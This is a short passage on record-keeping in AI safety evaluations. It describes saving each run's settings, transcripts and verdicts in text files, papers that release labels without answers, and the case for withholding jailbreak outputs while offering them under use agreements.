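Good records can be kept in ordinary text files. The software behind *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a paper on comparing the safety of models, saves the model names, settings, scoring instructions, transcript and verdict of each run this way. These files are enough to regenerate every result in the paper.

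Papers often release only their labels, which lets readers check just part of the measurement. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes with 6,400 saved labels, so anyone can recalculate its main table. But the records leave out the answers, so nobody can use them to check the judge, as the paper acknowledges.

A safety team may have good reason to withhold text, since a successful jailbreak may contain dangerous instructions and the prompts may belong to someone else. Kaplan published his labels and scores openly and offers most of the replies to researchers who sign a use agreement. A safety team could do the same with harmful answers, but it can't collect the March answers again in September if it didn't save them.
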